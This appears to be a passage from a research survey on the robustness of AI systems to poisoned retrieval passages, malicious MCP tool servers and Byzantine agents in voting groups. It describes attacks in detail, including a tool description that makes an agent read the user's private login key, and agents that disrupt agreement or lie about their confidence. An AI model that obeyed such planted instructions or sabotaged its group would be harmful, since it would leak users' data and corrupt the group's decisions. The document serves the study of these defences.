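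*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares sets of retrieved passages. Eight passages form 56 possible sets of three. The method finds the tightest cluster containing more than half of these sets and answers from the set at its centre. Its guarantee requires more than half the sets to be clean, meaning they contain no poisoned passage. One poisoned passage leaves 35 clean sets, which is enough, but two leave only 20. The default test, labelled as 20% poisoning, used one poisoned passage out of eight because Tan and colleagues rounded 1.6 down to one. Even with a very large number of passages, the guarantee's condition allows at most about 21% to be poisoned for sets of three, and 13% for sets of five.

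The certificate limits how far an attack can move the chosen set's embedding, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same. On Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, the average limit under attack was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, and no theorem relates this angle to whether the answer is correct. To conclude that the chosen set is clean, Tan and colleagues must also assume that sets containing a poisoned passage lie apart from the clean cluster.

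PRA-RAG did better in tests than its guarantee suggests. With four poisoned passages out of 20, only 49% of the sets of three and 28% of the sets of five were clean, yet attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. However, Tan and colleagues used existing attacks, and one designed against PRA-RAG might succeed more often.

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, measured performance with one to five poisoned passages out of ten. Their defence has a separate model read the question with each passage, and records how the passage changes that model's internal state. It discards passages whose effects are far from the geometric median, and passes at most five of the rest to the main model. They prove that no poisoned passage gets through if fewer than half of the passages are poisoned, the genuine ones have similar effects, and the poisoned ones have clearly different effects.

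These conditions become harder to meet as the number of poisoned passages $m$ rises. One of them multiplies the disagreement among genuine passages by $k/(k-2m)$. With ten passages ($k = 10$), this factor is 1.25 when one is poisoned and 5 when four are, so the genuine passages must agree four times as closely in the second case.

With up to two poisoned passages, attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded less than 14% of the time and accuracy stayed above 56% on all three datasets. With about four, the attacker's answers became more common than correct ones, and with five, accuracy on Natural Questions was 31%. Four out of ten passages is still a minority, so the theorem's other conditions must have failed for many questions.

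Quan and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks, in which the attackers knew how the defence worked but could not query the separate model. With one poisoned passage, these raised the attack success rate on HotpotQA from 8% to 11%. In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted passages that differed more from each other, which helped the attack most against defences that look for clusters or contradictions. They did not test RAGSentinel or PRA-RAG, but both rely on clusters.

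### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Tan and colleagues say they aim to make attacks succeed as rarely as possible while keeping accuracy under attack above a level the user chooses. This minimum accuracy is meant to rule out blanket refusal, much like the minimum usefulness $u$ in the earlier definition of the breakdown point.

The table compares undefended and defended systems when one passage is poisoned out of eight for PRA-RAG, or out of ten for the others. The undefended system comes first in each pair of figures. All the attacks are versions of PoisonedRAG.

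| Defence, model and dataset | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | 69% → 71% | 16% → 72% | 80% → 15% |
| PRA-RAG, Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 61% → 60% | 26% → 62% | 46% → 1% |
| PRA-RAG, Vicuna-7B, Natural Questions | 67% → 53% | 31% → 49% | 45% → 1% |
| RAGSentinel, Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 71% → 69% | 53% → 63% | 40% → 4% |
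| RAGSentinel, Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 76% → 61% | 43% → 60% | 51% → 6% |

PRA-RAG reduced ordinary accuracy by one percentage point with Mistral-7B and by 14 with Vicuna-7B. If an evaluator required at least 50% accuracy, PRA-RAG with Vicuna-7B would pass without an attack but fail with one poisoned passage. Its breakdown point would be 1/8, even though the attacker got the answer they wanted only 1% of the time.

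A defense can have a low attack success rate and still give many wrong answers. When Tan and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on HotpotQA, the attack success rate was 24% with RobustRAG and 3% with PRA-RAG. But RobustRAG answered 56% of questions correctly under attack, compared with 37% for PRA-RAG. PRA-RAG is therefore the better choice if the attacker's particular answer would be dangerous, and RobustRAG is better if any wrong answer is about equally bad.

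Defences can also slow a system down. In tests by Quan and colleagues on Natural Questions, answering a question took 0.49 seconds without a defence, 0.99 with RAGSentinel and 3.15 with RobustRAG. Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the percentages may be quite different for the large models behind commercial search products.

### Where certificates stop

RobustRAG's certificate assumes a limit on how many malicious passages reach the model, not on how many an attacker can plant. When Zou and colleagues set the retriever to return more than five passages, it still returned nearly all five planted ones. With ten retrieved passages, the attacker would therefore control about half, which is where RobustRAG's certified accuracy reached zero. Xiang and colleagues used Google Search, where getting five malicious pages into the top ten should be much harder than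 adding five files to a company's shared folder. An evaluator would have to count separately how many planted passages the retriever returns.

Some questions require facts from several passages. To find where a film's director was born, for example, a model may need one passage that names the director and another that gives the birthplace. A model that reads each passage separately can't connect these facts. Xiang and colleagues left such questions for future work and suggested splitting them into simpler ones.

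Voting also offers no protection when only one passage contains the answer, as may happen with a question about a clause in a particular contract. If the model answers "I don't know" for the other nine passages, the right answer gets one vote. One malicious passage can then tie the vote, and two can win it. Retrieving 20 passages instead of ten wouldn't help, because the others don't discuss the clause. Pathmanathan and colleagues criticise RobustRAG for relying on several passages that can each answer the question alone.

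## Malicious tools connected to an agent

Honest tools don't protect an AI agent by outvoting a malicious one, although honest clients can do this in federated learning and genuine passages can in retrieval. Adding more honest tools may even help the attacker. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) connected agents to one malicious tool provider and up to four honest ones, and attacks succeeded more often as the number of honest providers rose.

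### How one tool can misuse another

A language model can't open a file or send an email by itself. The software around the model gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. This text, known as the context, also contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool descriptions. The model can't reliably tell which parts are instructions to follow and which are only information.

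Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A program called an MCP server offers one or more tools, such as tools for reading files or querying a database. Any compatible agent can connect to the server and load the tools' descriptions. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 21,000 MCP-related endpoints worldwide in May 2026. Anyone can publish a server, and one agent often connects to several.

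A malicious server can therefore influence tools that belong to other servers. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool named "security_check", whose description contains an instruction to read the user's private login key before any file operation. When the user later asks for a new file, the agent first reads the key with its ordinary file tool. The attack works once the agent has loaded the description, even though the malicious tool never runs. Gray Swan's prompt injection contests tested the same weakness, but with the attacker's text in an email instead of a tool description.

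### More servers, more harm

Maloyan and Namiot used servers for files, code repositories, databases and the messaging service Slack, plus a malicious server of their own. The attacker controlled exactly one server in every configuration.

| Servers connected | Compromised fraction | Attack success rate | Rate at which attacks spread to other servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 47.8% | Not applicable |
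| 2 | 50% | 58.4% | 34.2% |
| 3 | 33% | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 20% | 78.3% | 72.4% |

The compromised fraction fell from 100% to 20% while the attack success rate rose by 30 percentage points. Someone who mistook this for a robustness curve would conclude that an agent becomes safer as the attacker's share grows.

This is probably because tools do different jobs, so their outputs can't be combined by majority vote. A database tool provides no check on a malicious weather tool, but it gives the attacker data to steal. If the agent also has a messaging tool, the attacker can use it to send the data out. An agent with one tool that reads private data and one that sends data out has one route for a leak, while an agent with three that read and two that send has six.

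The results fit a simple formula in which each additional honest server turns a fifth of the remaining failed attacks into successes. For $n$ servers, the attack success rate would be

$$A(n) = 1 - 0.522 \times 0.8^{\,n-1}.$$

This gives 58.2% for two servers, 66.6% for three and 78.6% for five, all within about half a percentage point of the measured values. It would predict 93% for ten servers. But four data points are too few to establish a law, and Maloyan and Namiot caution that agents with dozens of servers may behave differently.

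These results are consistent with the definition of a robustness curve, which keeps the system fixed while the attacker takes over more of it. Here the attacker always had one server while the system grew, so each row is a single point on a different curve. At a safety threshold of 90%, all four agents fail as soon as one server is malicious, so their breakdown points are 1/1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/5. These figures correctly suggest that the largest agent is the most fragile. However, they would have been the same if the honest servers had made no difference to the attack, so the breakdown point does not capture the main finding.

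Maloyan and Namiot don't give the number of trials or a margin of error for each row, and they report no result for four servers. The figure for one server is identical to their overall success rate for instructions hidden in retrieved data, so that row may measure a different kind of attack from the rest. The rise from 58.4% with two servers to 78.3% with five doesn't depend on the one-server row. More importantly, each new server probably gave the agent new abilities, so the results can't separate the effect of adding servers from the effect of those abilities.

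Other evidence on the number of tools is mixed. *Breaking Agents* (2024) found no strong correlation between how many tools an agent had and how often attacks succeeded. *SEAL* (2026) describes an attack tuned on an agent with three tools. The attack became less effective as the researchers added more tools, and it failed completely with 20. When they tuned it on larger sets, it succeeded about 67% of the time with 20 tools. A large set of tools may therefore stop an attacker who prepared for a small set, but not an attacker who knows roughly what the agent is connected to.

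### Isolation and usefulness

One defence is to stop information from one server from affecting the use of another. Maloyan and Namiot compared three levels of isolation:

| Flow of information between servers | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted (the MCP default) | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user approves | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Strict isolation makes an agent much less useful because people connect several servers to use them together. An agent that can't carry a setting from a file to a database query will fail at many ordinary tasks.

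Suppose an evaluator requires that at least 90% of attacks fail and that the agent completes at least 80% of its tasks. None of the three settings meets both requirements. The first two fail on safety once one server is malicious. Strict isolation meets the safety requirement but completes only 61.8% of tasks, so its breakdown point is 0 if that figure was measured without an attack.

The middle setting also depends on users reading each approval request, and Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that people may click "Allow" out of habit. Their proposed extension to MCP uses this setting by default, but the 8.7% success rate they report for attacks across servers with the extension matches strict isolation rather than user approval. It is therefore unclear how much usefulness the extension would sacrifice. A simpler defence, telling the model not to pass data between servers without permission,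 only reduced the success rate from 61.3% to 47.2%.

### Newer models

The three models in this experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all date from 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated the server-count test on current models.

The closest is a much larger experiment from July 2026, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026). It tested 18 models in 45 attack scenarios, using 12 software frameworks for building agents. Each agent had one malicious server and one honest server, which offered five tools for files and web requests. Attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time overall, compared with 58.4% for two servers in the earlier study. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro.

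The two studies used different attacks and different definitions of success, so the difference between 22.9% and 58.4% doesn't measure progress. But the newest Claude models, all below 2%, resisted these attacks far better than most others. The attacks were fixed in advance, and an adaptive attacker might do better. Because the number of servers never changed, it is also impossible to tell whether four more honest servers would raise Claude Fable 5's 0.4% slightly or several times.

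Newer models have not improved against every attack. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied WebMCP, a related protocol that lets web pages offer tools to agents. When a malicious script replaced a genuine tool with a fake one of the same name before the session began, every run leaked data, both on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and on the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Attacks that relied on a misleading description succeeded 74% of the time on the older models and 59% on the newer ones. A better model can learn to distrust a strange instruction, but it can't choose the genuine tool if only the fake one is on its list.

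### What the benchmarks vary

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also tested malicious tools. The table compares these two benchmarks with MCPTox and the WebMCP study.

| Study | What the attacker controls | Main results reported |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One poisoned tool beside a real server's own tools | Attack success by model and attack type |
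| Zhang and colleagues | Malicious tools or poisoned data, depending on the attack | Attack success, tasks completed under attack, and a score combining them |
| Lee and colleagues | A tool added to a web page or replacing a genuine one | Attack success and task completion, by attack type and timing |
| Liu and colleagues | A poisoned tool, either new or already trusted | Attack success and task completion by model |

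None of the four plots results against the number or share of malicious tools. Zhang and colleagues come closest by comparing agents with and without benign tools. Some of their attacks also need two malicious tools, but the type of attack changes too. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) compared one malicious tool description with two. A second one made the attack more successful when both promoted the same tool and the attacker had little information to prepare with. Two data points are too few for a curve, however, and the attacker's only goal was to get a particular tool chosen.

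Wang and colleagues may already have the data to check whether attack success rises with the number of genuine tools. Their 45 servers have 353 genuine tools, or about eight each, and every test adds one poisoned tool. If the servers differ enough in size, someone could group the existing results by the number of genuine tools and compare attack success across the groups.

Scores from different benchmarks are difficult to compare. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an attack success rate of 34.3% in MCPTox and 89.3% in *When the Manual Lies*. The gap may be partly because MCPTox counts an attack as failed if the agent calls the poisoned tool itself, since a user might notice the call. A safety evaluator would be unlikely to count that as a successful defence.

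Zhang and colleagues multiply the share of tasks completed under attack by the share of attacks that fail, so that an agent that refuses everything scores zero. But an agent that completes 90% of tasks and resists 60% of attacks gets the same 54% as one that completes 60% and resists 90%. Applied to the three isolation settings, the formula gives 36%, 60% and 56%. It would rank user approval slightly above strict isolation, even though attacks succeed more than three times as often under user approval.

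### Should some tools count for more?

A plain count gives a calculator the same weight as a bank-transfer tool, and some evidence suggests this is wrong. Liu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 95.2% of the time through a trusted existing tool and 82.8% through a newly added one. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) reports that attack success rose significantly when the researchers poisoned four of the most critical and frequently used tools in a standard benchmark.

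An evaluator could give each tool $i$ a weight $w_i$ for what it is permitted to do. With $s(C,a)$ as before, the weighted breakdown point would be

$$\varepsilon^{w}_{t} = \min_{C\,:\,\min_a s(C,a) < t}\; \frac{\sum_{i \in C} w_i}{\sum_{i} w_i},$$

the smallest share of the agent's total permissions that an attacker must control to push the score below the threshold.

For example, an agent might have a weather tool of weight 0, a file tool of weight 5 and an email tool of weight 5. If all three share a context, an attacker who controls the weather tool can make the agent read a private file and email it, so the weighted breakdown point is 0. Under perfect isolation, the attacker would have to control the file tool or the email tool, which raises the weighted breakdown point to 5/10. The unweighted breakdown point is 1/3 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the improvement.

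Real defences also suggest that permissions matter. When Lee and colleagues limited the data that third-party tools could receive, agents still called the malicious tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker. In the experiment by Shaikh and Montaruli, the framework AG2 had the lowest attack success rate, 4.6%, because it rarely completed the outgoing requests that the attacks needed, even though the models still produced them.

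However, adding up one weight per tool ignores how tools combine. Permission to read and permission to write may each be harmless alone but harmful when one agent has both. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave agents eight honest servers, with no attacker, and tracked whether the agents copied login credentials from one tool or storage location to another. GPT-5.4 did this in 74.4% of runs when the task was to save information from a web page, but in 2.6% when it was to write a document based on files.

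Choosing the weights is also hard. MCP servers declare their own capabilities, and the protocol gives an agent no way to check them. In one scenario, Lee and colleagues got agents to call a malicious tool in 87% of runs just by labelling it read-only, although a similar label worked only 6% of the time in their wider tests. Weights should therefore reflect the access the agent's owner has actually granted. Even official scales can be crude. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found that Microsoft's own scale gives the same level to a set of permissions that reaches 355 endpoints and one that reaches 11.

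For now, evaluators would do better to report the plain count with each tool's permissions and the isolation between tools. A weighted figure could be a useful addition if they publish the weights. To test whether permissions matter more than the number of servers, they could keep one malicious server and add four benign ones that can do very little, such as a clock and a calculator. They could then repeat the test with four that can read files or send messages. If attack success rose only in the second case, the number of servers in the original experiment was a proxy for their permissions.

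## Malicious members in a group of agents that must agree

Agents that all work on the same question can, at least in principle, outvote a malicious one, unlike tools with different jobs. Two studies of such groups reached nearly opposite results. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported reliable answers from groups in which six of seven agents (85.7%) were malicious. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) found that one malicious agent was enough to stop eight honest ones from agreeing, and that groups with no malicious agent succeeded in only 41.6% of runs. The studies used different tasks and different definitions of a malicious agent.

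### Six weak agents and one strong one

Zheng and colleagues connected seven agents in several patterns, including a star and a complete network, in which every agent sees every other agent's answers. The honest agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and the "malicious" ones on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model. Both had the same ordinary instructions to be helpful and solve the problem step by step. The agents answered ten school maths problems, picked so that the strong model would usually succeed and the weak one would often fail. They then read each other's answers and could revise their own.

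In the complete network with one strong agent and six weak ones, the group got nine of the ten problems right. But the weak agents had got at least 34 of their 60 answers right before any discussion, since 44 of the group's 70 initial answers were correct and the strong agent gave at most ten of those. If the six had deliberately given only wrong answers, at most ten of the 70 initial answers would have been correct.

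The second task, ten harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game, was harder for the weak agents. In the complete network, only 19 of the 70 first answers were acceptable, but the group ended up with an acceptable answer to eight of the ten questions. Discussion evidently helped, probably because the weak agents would change their answers when they saw a better one, which a malicious agent would not do. In a star network with a weak agent at the centre, the group succeeded on only one of the ten questions.

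The paper concludes that language-model agents are more reliable than "traditional" agents, whose answers the researchers supplied directly. But its main table compares groups with six bad language-model agents to groups with two or three bad traditional ones. The traditional groups got everything right because four or five of their seven votes were correct, which is enough to win a majority vote. The language-model groups scored between 10% and 90%. The researchers varied the number of bad agents from one to six, so they could probably plot both kinds of group at the same fractions of bad agents.

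They also built a method that gives more weight to confident agents. In one version, each agent states its confidence, and in the second, a small classifier estimates it from the model's internal state. In tests of the second version on maths problems, the six weak agents appear to have started with the wrong answer every time, and in the complete network all seven agents finished with the right one. The same happened with 14 weak agents out of 15. The method is impressive at correcting honest mistakes, but an agent that adopts the right answer when it sees one is not malicious in any ordinary sense.

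### One agent that wants the talks to fail

In the game that Berdoz and colleagues designed, each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent announces a number with a short justification, reads what the others announced and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all the honest agents hold the same number and it is one of their starting numbers. This should be close to the easiest case of agreement, because no agent has a reason to prefer one number over another.

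Even so, the groups often failed without an attacker. Over 600 runs, Qwen3-14B succeeded 67.4% of the time and the smaller Qwen3-8B only 15.8%, which gives the overall figure of 41.6%. Success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. Just mentioning in the instructions that malicious agents might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. A simple program in which each agent announces its starting number and everyone adopts the lowest would succeed every time.

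The researchers then put one to four Byzantine agents in a group with eight honest Qwen3-14B agents and ran each combination 25 times. The Byzantine agents were told to stop the honest ones from settling on the same number while appearing cooperative, and they won if time ran out. A single Byzantine agent was enough to make agreement collapse. By the classical 3*f* + 1 rule, a group of nine should tolerate two, and these were weaker than the Byzantine agents the rule covers because they had to send everyone the same message. But the rule assumes that honest members follow a fixed procedure exactly, whereas these agents had to work out how to agree as they went along.

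In nearly all the failures, the talks stalled; the honest agents rarely settled on an invalid number. The attack therefore greatly reduced the group's usefulness score $U(m)$, defined earlier, but hardly affected its safety score $S(m)$. How much stalling matters depends on the group's job. It loses no money when agents must agree before a bank transfer goes through, but it could destroy an overheating machine that they must agree to shut down.

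Some details of the game may have made stalling easier. At one point, the instructions told honest agents that *all* agents had to propose the same number to win, which a single holdout can prevent forever. The malicious agents also counted towards the total in the vote to stop. With one attacker, stopping required six of nine votes, so the vote could pass without two of the eight honest agents even if the attacker refused. With three or four attackers, it required all eight honest agents if the attackers refused. The group also grew from nine to 12 as the researchers added attackers, and larger groups did worse even without an attack. Replacing honest agents with malicious ones in a group of fixed size would separate the effect of attackers from that of group size.

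If an evaluator required 90% success, these groups would have a breakdown point of 0 rather than tolerating six bad agents out of seven, because on average they fall well short of 90% even with no attacker.

### An agent that lies about its confidence

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) connects the two studies by distinguishing faulty agents, which follow the rules but make mistakes, from adversarial agents, which can do anything. By this distinction, the agents that Zheng and colleagues called malicious were only faulty.

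Lee and colleagues retested the confidence-weighted method with four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary. The adversary gave answers from a weak model and always claimed 100% confidence. On AIME 2025, a difficult maths competition for school students, the strong agents answered about three quarters of the problems correctly before the discussion. Afterwards, the group got none right in any of the three networks tested. The method favours the most confident agent, so an agent that lies about its confidence can decide the group's answer every time. The breakdown point is therefore 1/7 for any threshold that the group meets without an attack.

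In this retest, agents reported their own confidence. A confidence score taken from an adversary's internal state would be harder to fake, but only if someone else runs the adversary's model and can inspect it. An attacker who brings their own agent to a group could report any score they liked.

### Why a malicious majority wins a vote

One of the maths problems in the first study asks how many flowers are in a garden with ten yellow flowers, 80% more purple ones, and a quarter as many green ones as yellow and purple combined. Suppose three agents answer 35 and four answer 40. The three could be honest and the four malicious, or the other way round. If malicious agents can argue as convincingly as honest ones, the messages look the same in both cases. Any rule based only on the messages must then give the same answer in both, so it will be wrong in one of them. A majority vote gives 40 in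 both. This is essentially Oja's argument about two clusters of data, with agents in place of measurements.

An honest agent can resist a malicious majority by checking the answer. Ten yellow, 18 purple and seven green flowers make 35, so the agent can reject 40 however many others support it. But if the group then votes, the four malicious agents still win. To prevent this, whoever uses the result must also be able to check it or know which agent to trust, and then one honest agent out of seven can be enough. In the game with numbers from 0 to 50, there is nothing to check, because every honest starting number is equally good.

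Lee and colleagues built a method around this idea. Each agent scores the other agents' answers and ignores the scores they claim for themselves. It discards up to three answers it considers worse than its own, then revises its answer using the rest. In a test on HMMT, another maths competition, four honest agents running GPT-5.6-sol faced three adversaries. The group got 93% of problems right with this method and 10% with the confidence-weighted method.

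However, each of the four honest agents had solved every problem correctly before the discussion, so a simple vote at that point would have favoured the right answer four to three each time and scored 100%. Self-checking prevented most of the damage that discussion could do, but in this test the group would have done better without discussing the problems at all. Self-checking also depends on the agents' judgement, and Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident agent may give correct answers a low score and discard them.

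### Adding bad agents one at a time

A few experiments vary the number of bad agents, which gives at least part of a robustness curve. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tests four agents that answer physics questions and can all read each other's messages, with up to three of them compromised. In one attack, a language model rewrites the compromised agents' messages to introduce errors. The paper's defence passes each message through a separate model and uses attention, meaning how much weight that model gives each word, to estimate whether the message is false, illogical, off topic or otherwise untrustworthy. It then blocks suspicious messages.

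| Compromised agents (out of 4) | Wrong answers without the defence | Wrong answers with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.6% | 42.6% |
| 1 | 74.5% | 49.1% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 50.4% |
| 3 | 77.4% | 54.2% |

Without the defence, the first bad agent added 35 percentage points to the error rate, and the next two together added only three points. With the defence, the error rate rose more gradually, and the group still got 46% of answers right when three of its four members were compromised. Counting votes could not achieve this, but the defence can because it judges what a message says rather than how many agents agree with it.

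However, the paper did not test an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to get past this defence. It argues that an attacker could not realistically see the trust scores needed for such an attack. The paper also slightly overstates one result. With three compromised agents, the success rate of another attack, which tries to make the group refuse its task, is below 25% in the text but 28.4% in the table.

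Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, tested a group in which some agents write answers and others score them. The system combines each answer's scores with a geometric median and picks the answer with the highest combined score. Starting with eight honest evaluators, they added malicious ones that gave full marks to a malicious answer and zero to the others. The system still chose a correct answer with six malicious evaluators out of 14, but chose the malicious answer with seven out of 15.

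The system failed with seven malicious evaluators out of 15, while honest evaluators were still in the majority. Jo and Park take this as confirmation of the geometric median's theoretical limit, but its breakdown point with 15 scores is 8/15. The breakdown point is the fraction of bad scores needed to shift the median without limit. But on a scale with a maximum of 100, a small shift is enough to change which answer comes first. Seven evaluators giving identical scores can also outweigh eight honest ones who disagree with each other. With only three malicious evaluators, some honest answers already ranked below the malicious one, although the system did not yet choose it. These results come from a single question, and honest evaluators could easily spot the malicious answer because it contained an advertisement and altered numbers.

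An experiment on democratic decision-making covered the widest range of compromised fractions, from 0% to 90%. Ten agents invested shared resources over 30 rounds, using direct votes, elected representatives or votes they could delegate to each other. The compromised agents had instructions to waste the group's resources while appearing reasonable. Decision-making broke down only when the share of these saboteurs was very high. But they tended to drift back towards cooperation despite their instructions, so the groups may have looked more robust than they were. For example, if 60% of a group are saboteurs and half of them start to cooperate, only 30% of the agents are doing harm.

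Language models have usually been trained extensively to be helpful, so agents assigned a malicious role in these tests may often fail to act maliciously. An evaluator can check for this by recording how often those agents did something harmful. Another option is to script their behaviour, though this makes them less adaptable.

A similar problem may affect the tests by Lee and colleagues, in which the adversaries only repeated a weak model's answers and lied about their confidence. The researchers kept four strong agents in a complete network of seven and replaced weak honest agents with adversaries. The self-checking method got 83% of problems right with one adversary, 87% with two and 93% with three. A true robustness curve can't rise as adversaries are added. The increase could easily be chance, since it amounts to only three more correct answers out of 30. It could also mean that the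 adversaries did less harm than the weak agents they replaced.

### Seven copies with one flaw

So far, the number of compromised agents has been something the researcher chose. In practice it also depends on whether the agents share weaknesses. Suppose seven agents vote, and an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each one. If these chances are independent, the probability of compromising at least four is

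$$\sum_{k=4}^{7}\binom{7}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{\,7-k} \approx 0.27\%.$$

If the seven agents are copies of one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it gets all seven votes, and one who doesn't gets none. If the chance of finding a flaw is 10%, the probability of losing the majority is also 10%, about 37 times as high as for seven independent agents that each have a 10% chance of being compromised. Increasing the group to 15 would reduce the risk to about 0.003% for independent agents but leave it at 10% for copies.

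deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, proposed using the 3*f* + 1 rule to protect critical AI systems, with at least four models to tolerate one failure. They warned that identical copies could all fail in the same way, and recommended models with different designs and training data, ideally from different companies. Recent measurements suggest that even models from different companies are far from independent.

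Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges made mistakes on the same examples. The correlation between judges' errors (0 for independent judges, 1 for identical ones) averaged 0.21 for ten judges based on five small open models and was 0.56 for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These three were right 91–93% of the time, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

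To see what such correlations could do to a vote, one needs an assumption about how the voters share their errors. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which studied AI trading signals, used a standard model in which all voters have the same chance of error, but that chance varies randomly from case to case. Applied to seven voters who each have a 10% chance of compromise on average, it gives these results:

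| Correlation between voters | Chance of losing the majority |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.27% |
| 0.21 | 4.4% |
| 0.56 | 8.7% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% |

A correlation of 0.56 removes most of the protection. These figures are based on ordinary mistakes, which may not be an accurate guide to how an attack would spread. There is some direct evidence that models share vulnerabilities to attack. In the indirect prompt injection contest, attacks that had beaten one model often worked on others, though few worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

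Another way to express the loss is as an effective number of votes. For $n$ voters whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. To get a wrong majority, an attacker would not need to compromise any models on those 51 items, but would need to compromise five of the nine on the 290 items that every model got right.

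Running one model repeatedly adds very little information. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude voted on behalf of simulated citizens and cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that errors in rough numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.91 between runs of the same model and 0.59 between different models. By the formula above, seven runs of one model are worth 1.1 independent estimates, and one run each of seven models is worth 1.5.

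Findings differ on whether it helps to choose models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated as different versions of Gemini. Mixing strong and weak models helped more in their study, where adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8.

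But weak voters can lower accuracy. This mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a larger loss, from 90.5% for the best single model to 84.3% for a majority vote of 15 models. A company that worries mainly about attacks might accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange for voters that are harder to compromise together.

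Identical agents raise the same counting problem as several passages from one website. Seven copies of one model that vote by majority have a breakdown point of 4/7 if the evaluator counts agents, but 1/1 if the evaluator counts models, since there is only one. An attacker who has to break into each agent separately must succeed four times, while one who finds a prompt that works on the shared model has to succeed only once.

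## Faulty agents in teams with different roles

If seven interchangeable agents vote, it doesn't matter which four an attacker compromises. But in many teams of AI agents, one agent plans, another writes code and a third tests it. Two attacks that compromise the same fraction of such a team can do very different amounts of harm.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested a team of four agents on 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps. Without faults, the team got 28% right. Accuracy fell to 16% when the researchers rewrote the instructions of the solver, the agent that works out the answer, so that it made subtle mistakes. Making the critic faulty as well reduced accuracy to 14%, but making the planner faulty instead of the critic reduced it to 2%, even though the compromised fraction was 2/4 in both cases.

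The difference between 14% and 2% is only six questions. A second method, which inserted errors directly into the agents' messages, gave 14% and 12%. Still, it makes sense that a bad plan would do more damage, because every later step depends on it.

### One faulty agent in six teams

The main experiment by Huang and colleagues tested six existing systems, with one faulty agent at a time. The tasks were writing code, solving arithmetic problems, translating, and judging which of two chatbot answers was better. The systems had three structures. In a linear team, each agent hands its work to the next. In a flat team, agents talk to each other as equals. In a hierarchical team, one agent is above others that discuss the task. The table shows the loss on a 100-point scale, averaged across GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and both ways of creating faults.

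| Structure | Systems and number of agents | Compromised fraction | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MetaGPT (5), Self-collaboration (3) | 1/5, 1/3 | 23.7 points |
| Flat | Camel (2), SPP (2 to 5) | 1/2, 1/5 to 1/2 | 10.5 points |
| Hierarchical | MAD (3), AgentVerse (4) | 1/3, 1/4 | 5.5 points |

One faulty agent made up a fifth of one team and half of another. The linear teams lost the most performance, even though their compromised fractions were among the smallest. In a linear team, usually only one agent does each job, so its mistakes pass straight to the next agent. The top agent in a hierarchical team often sees several answers to the same question and can choose between them.

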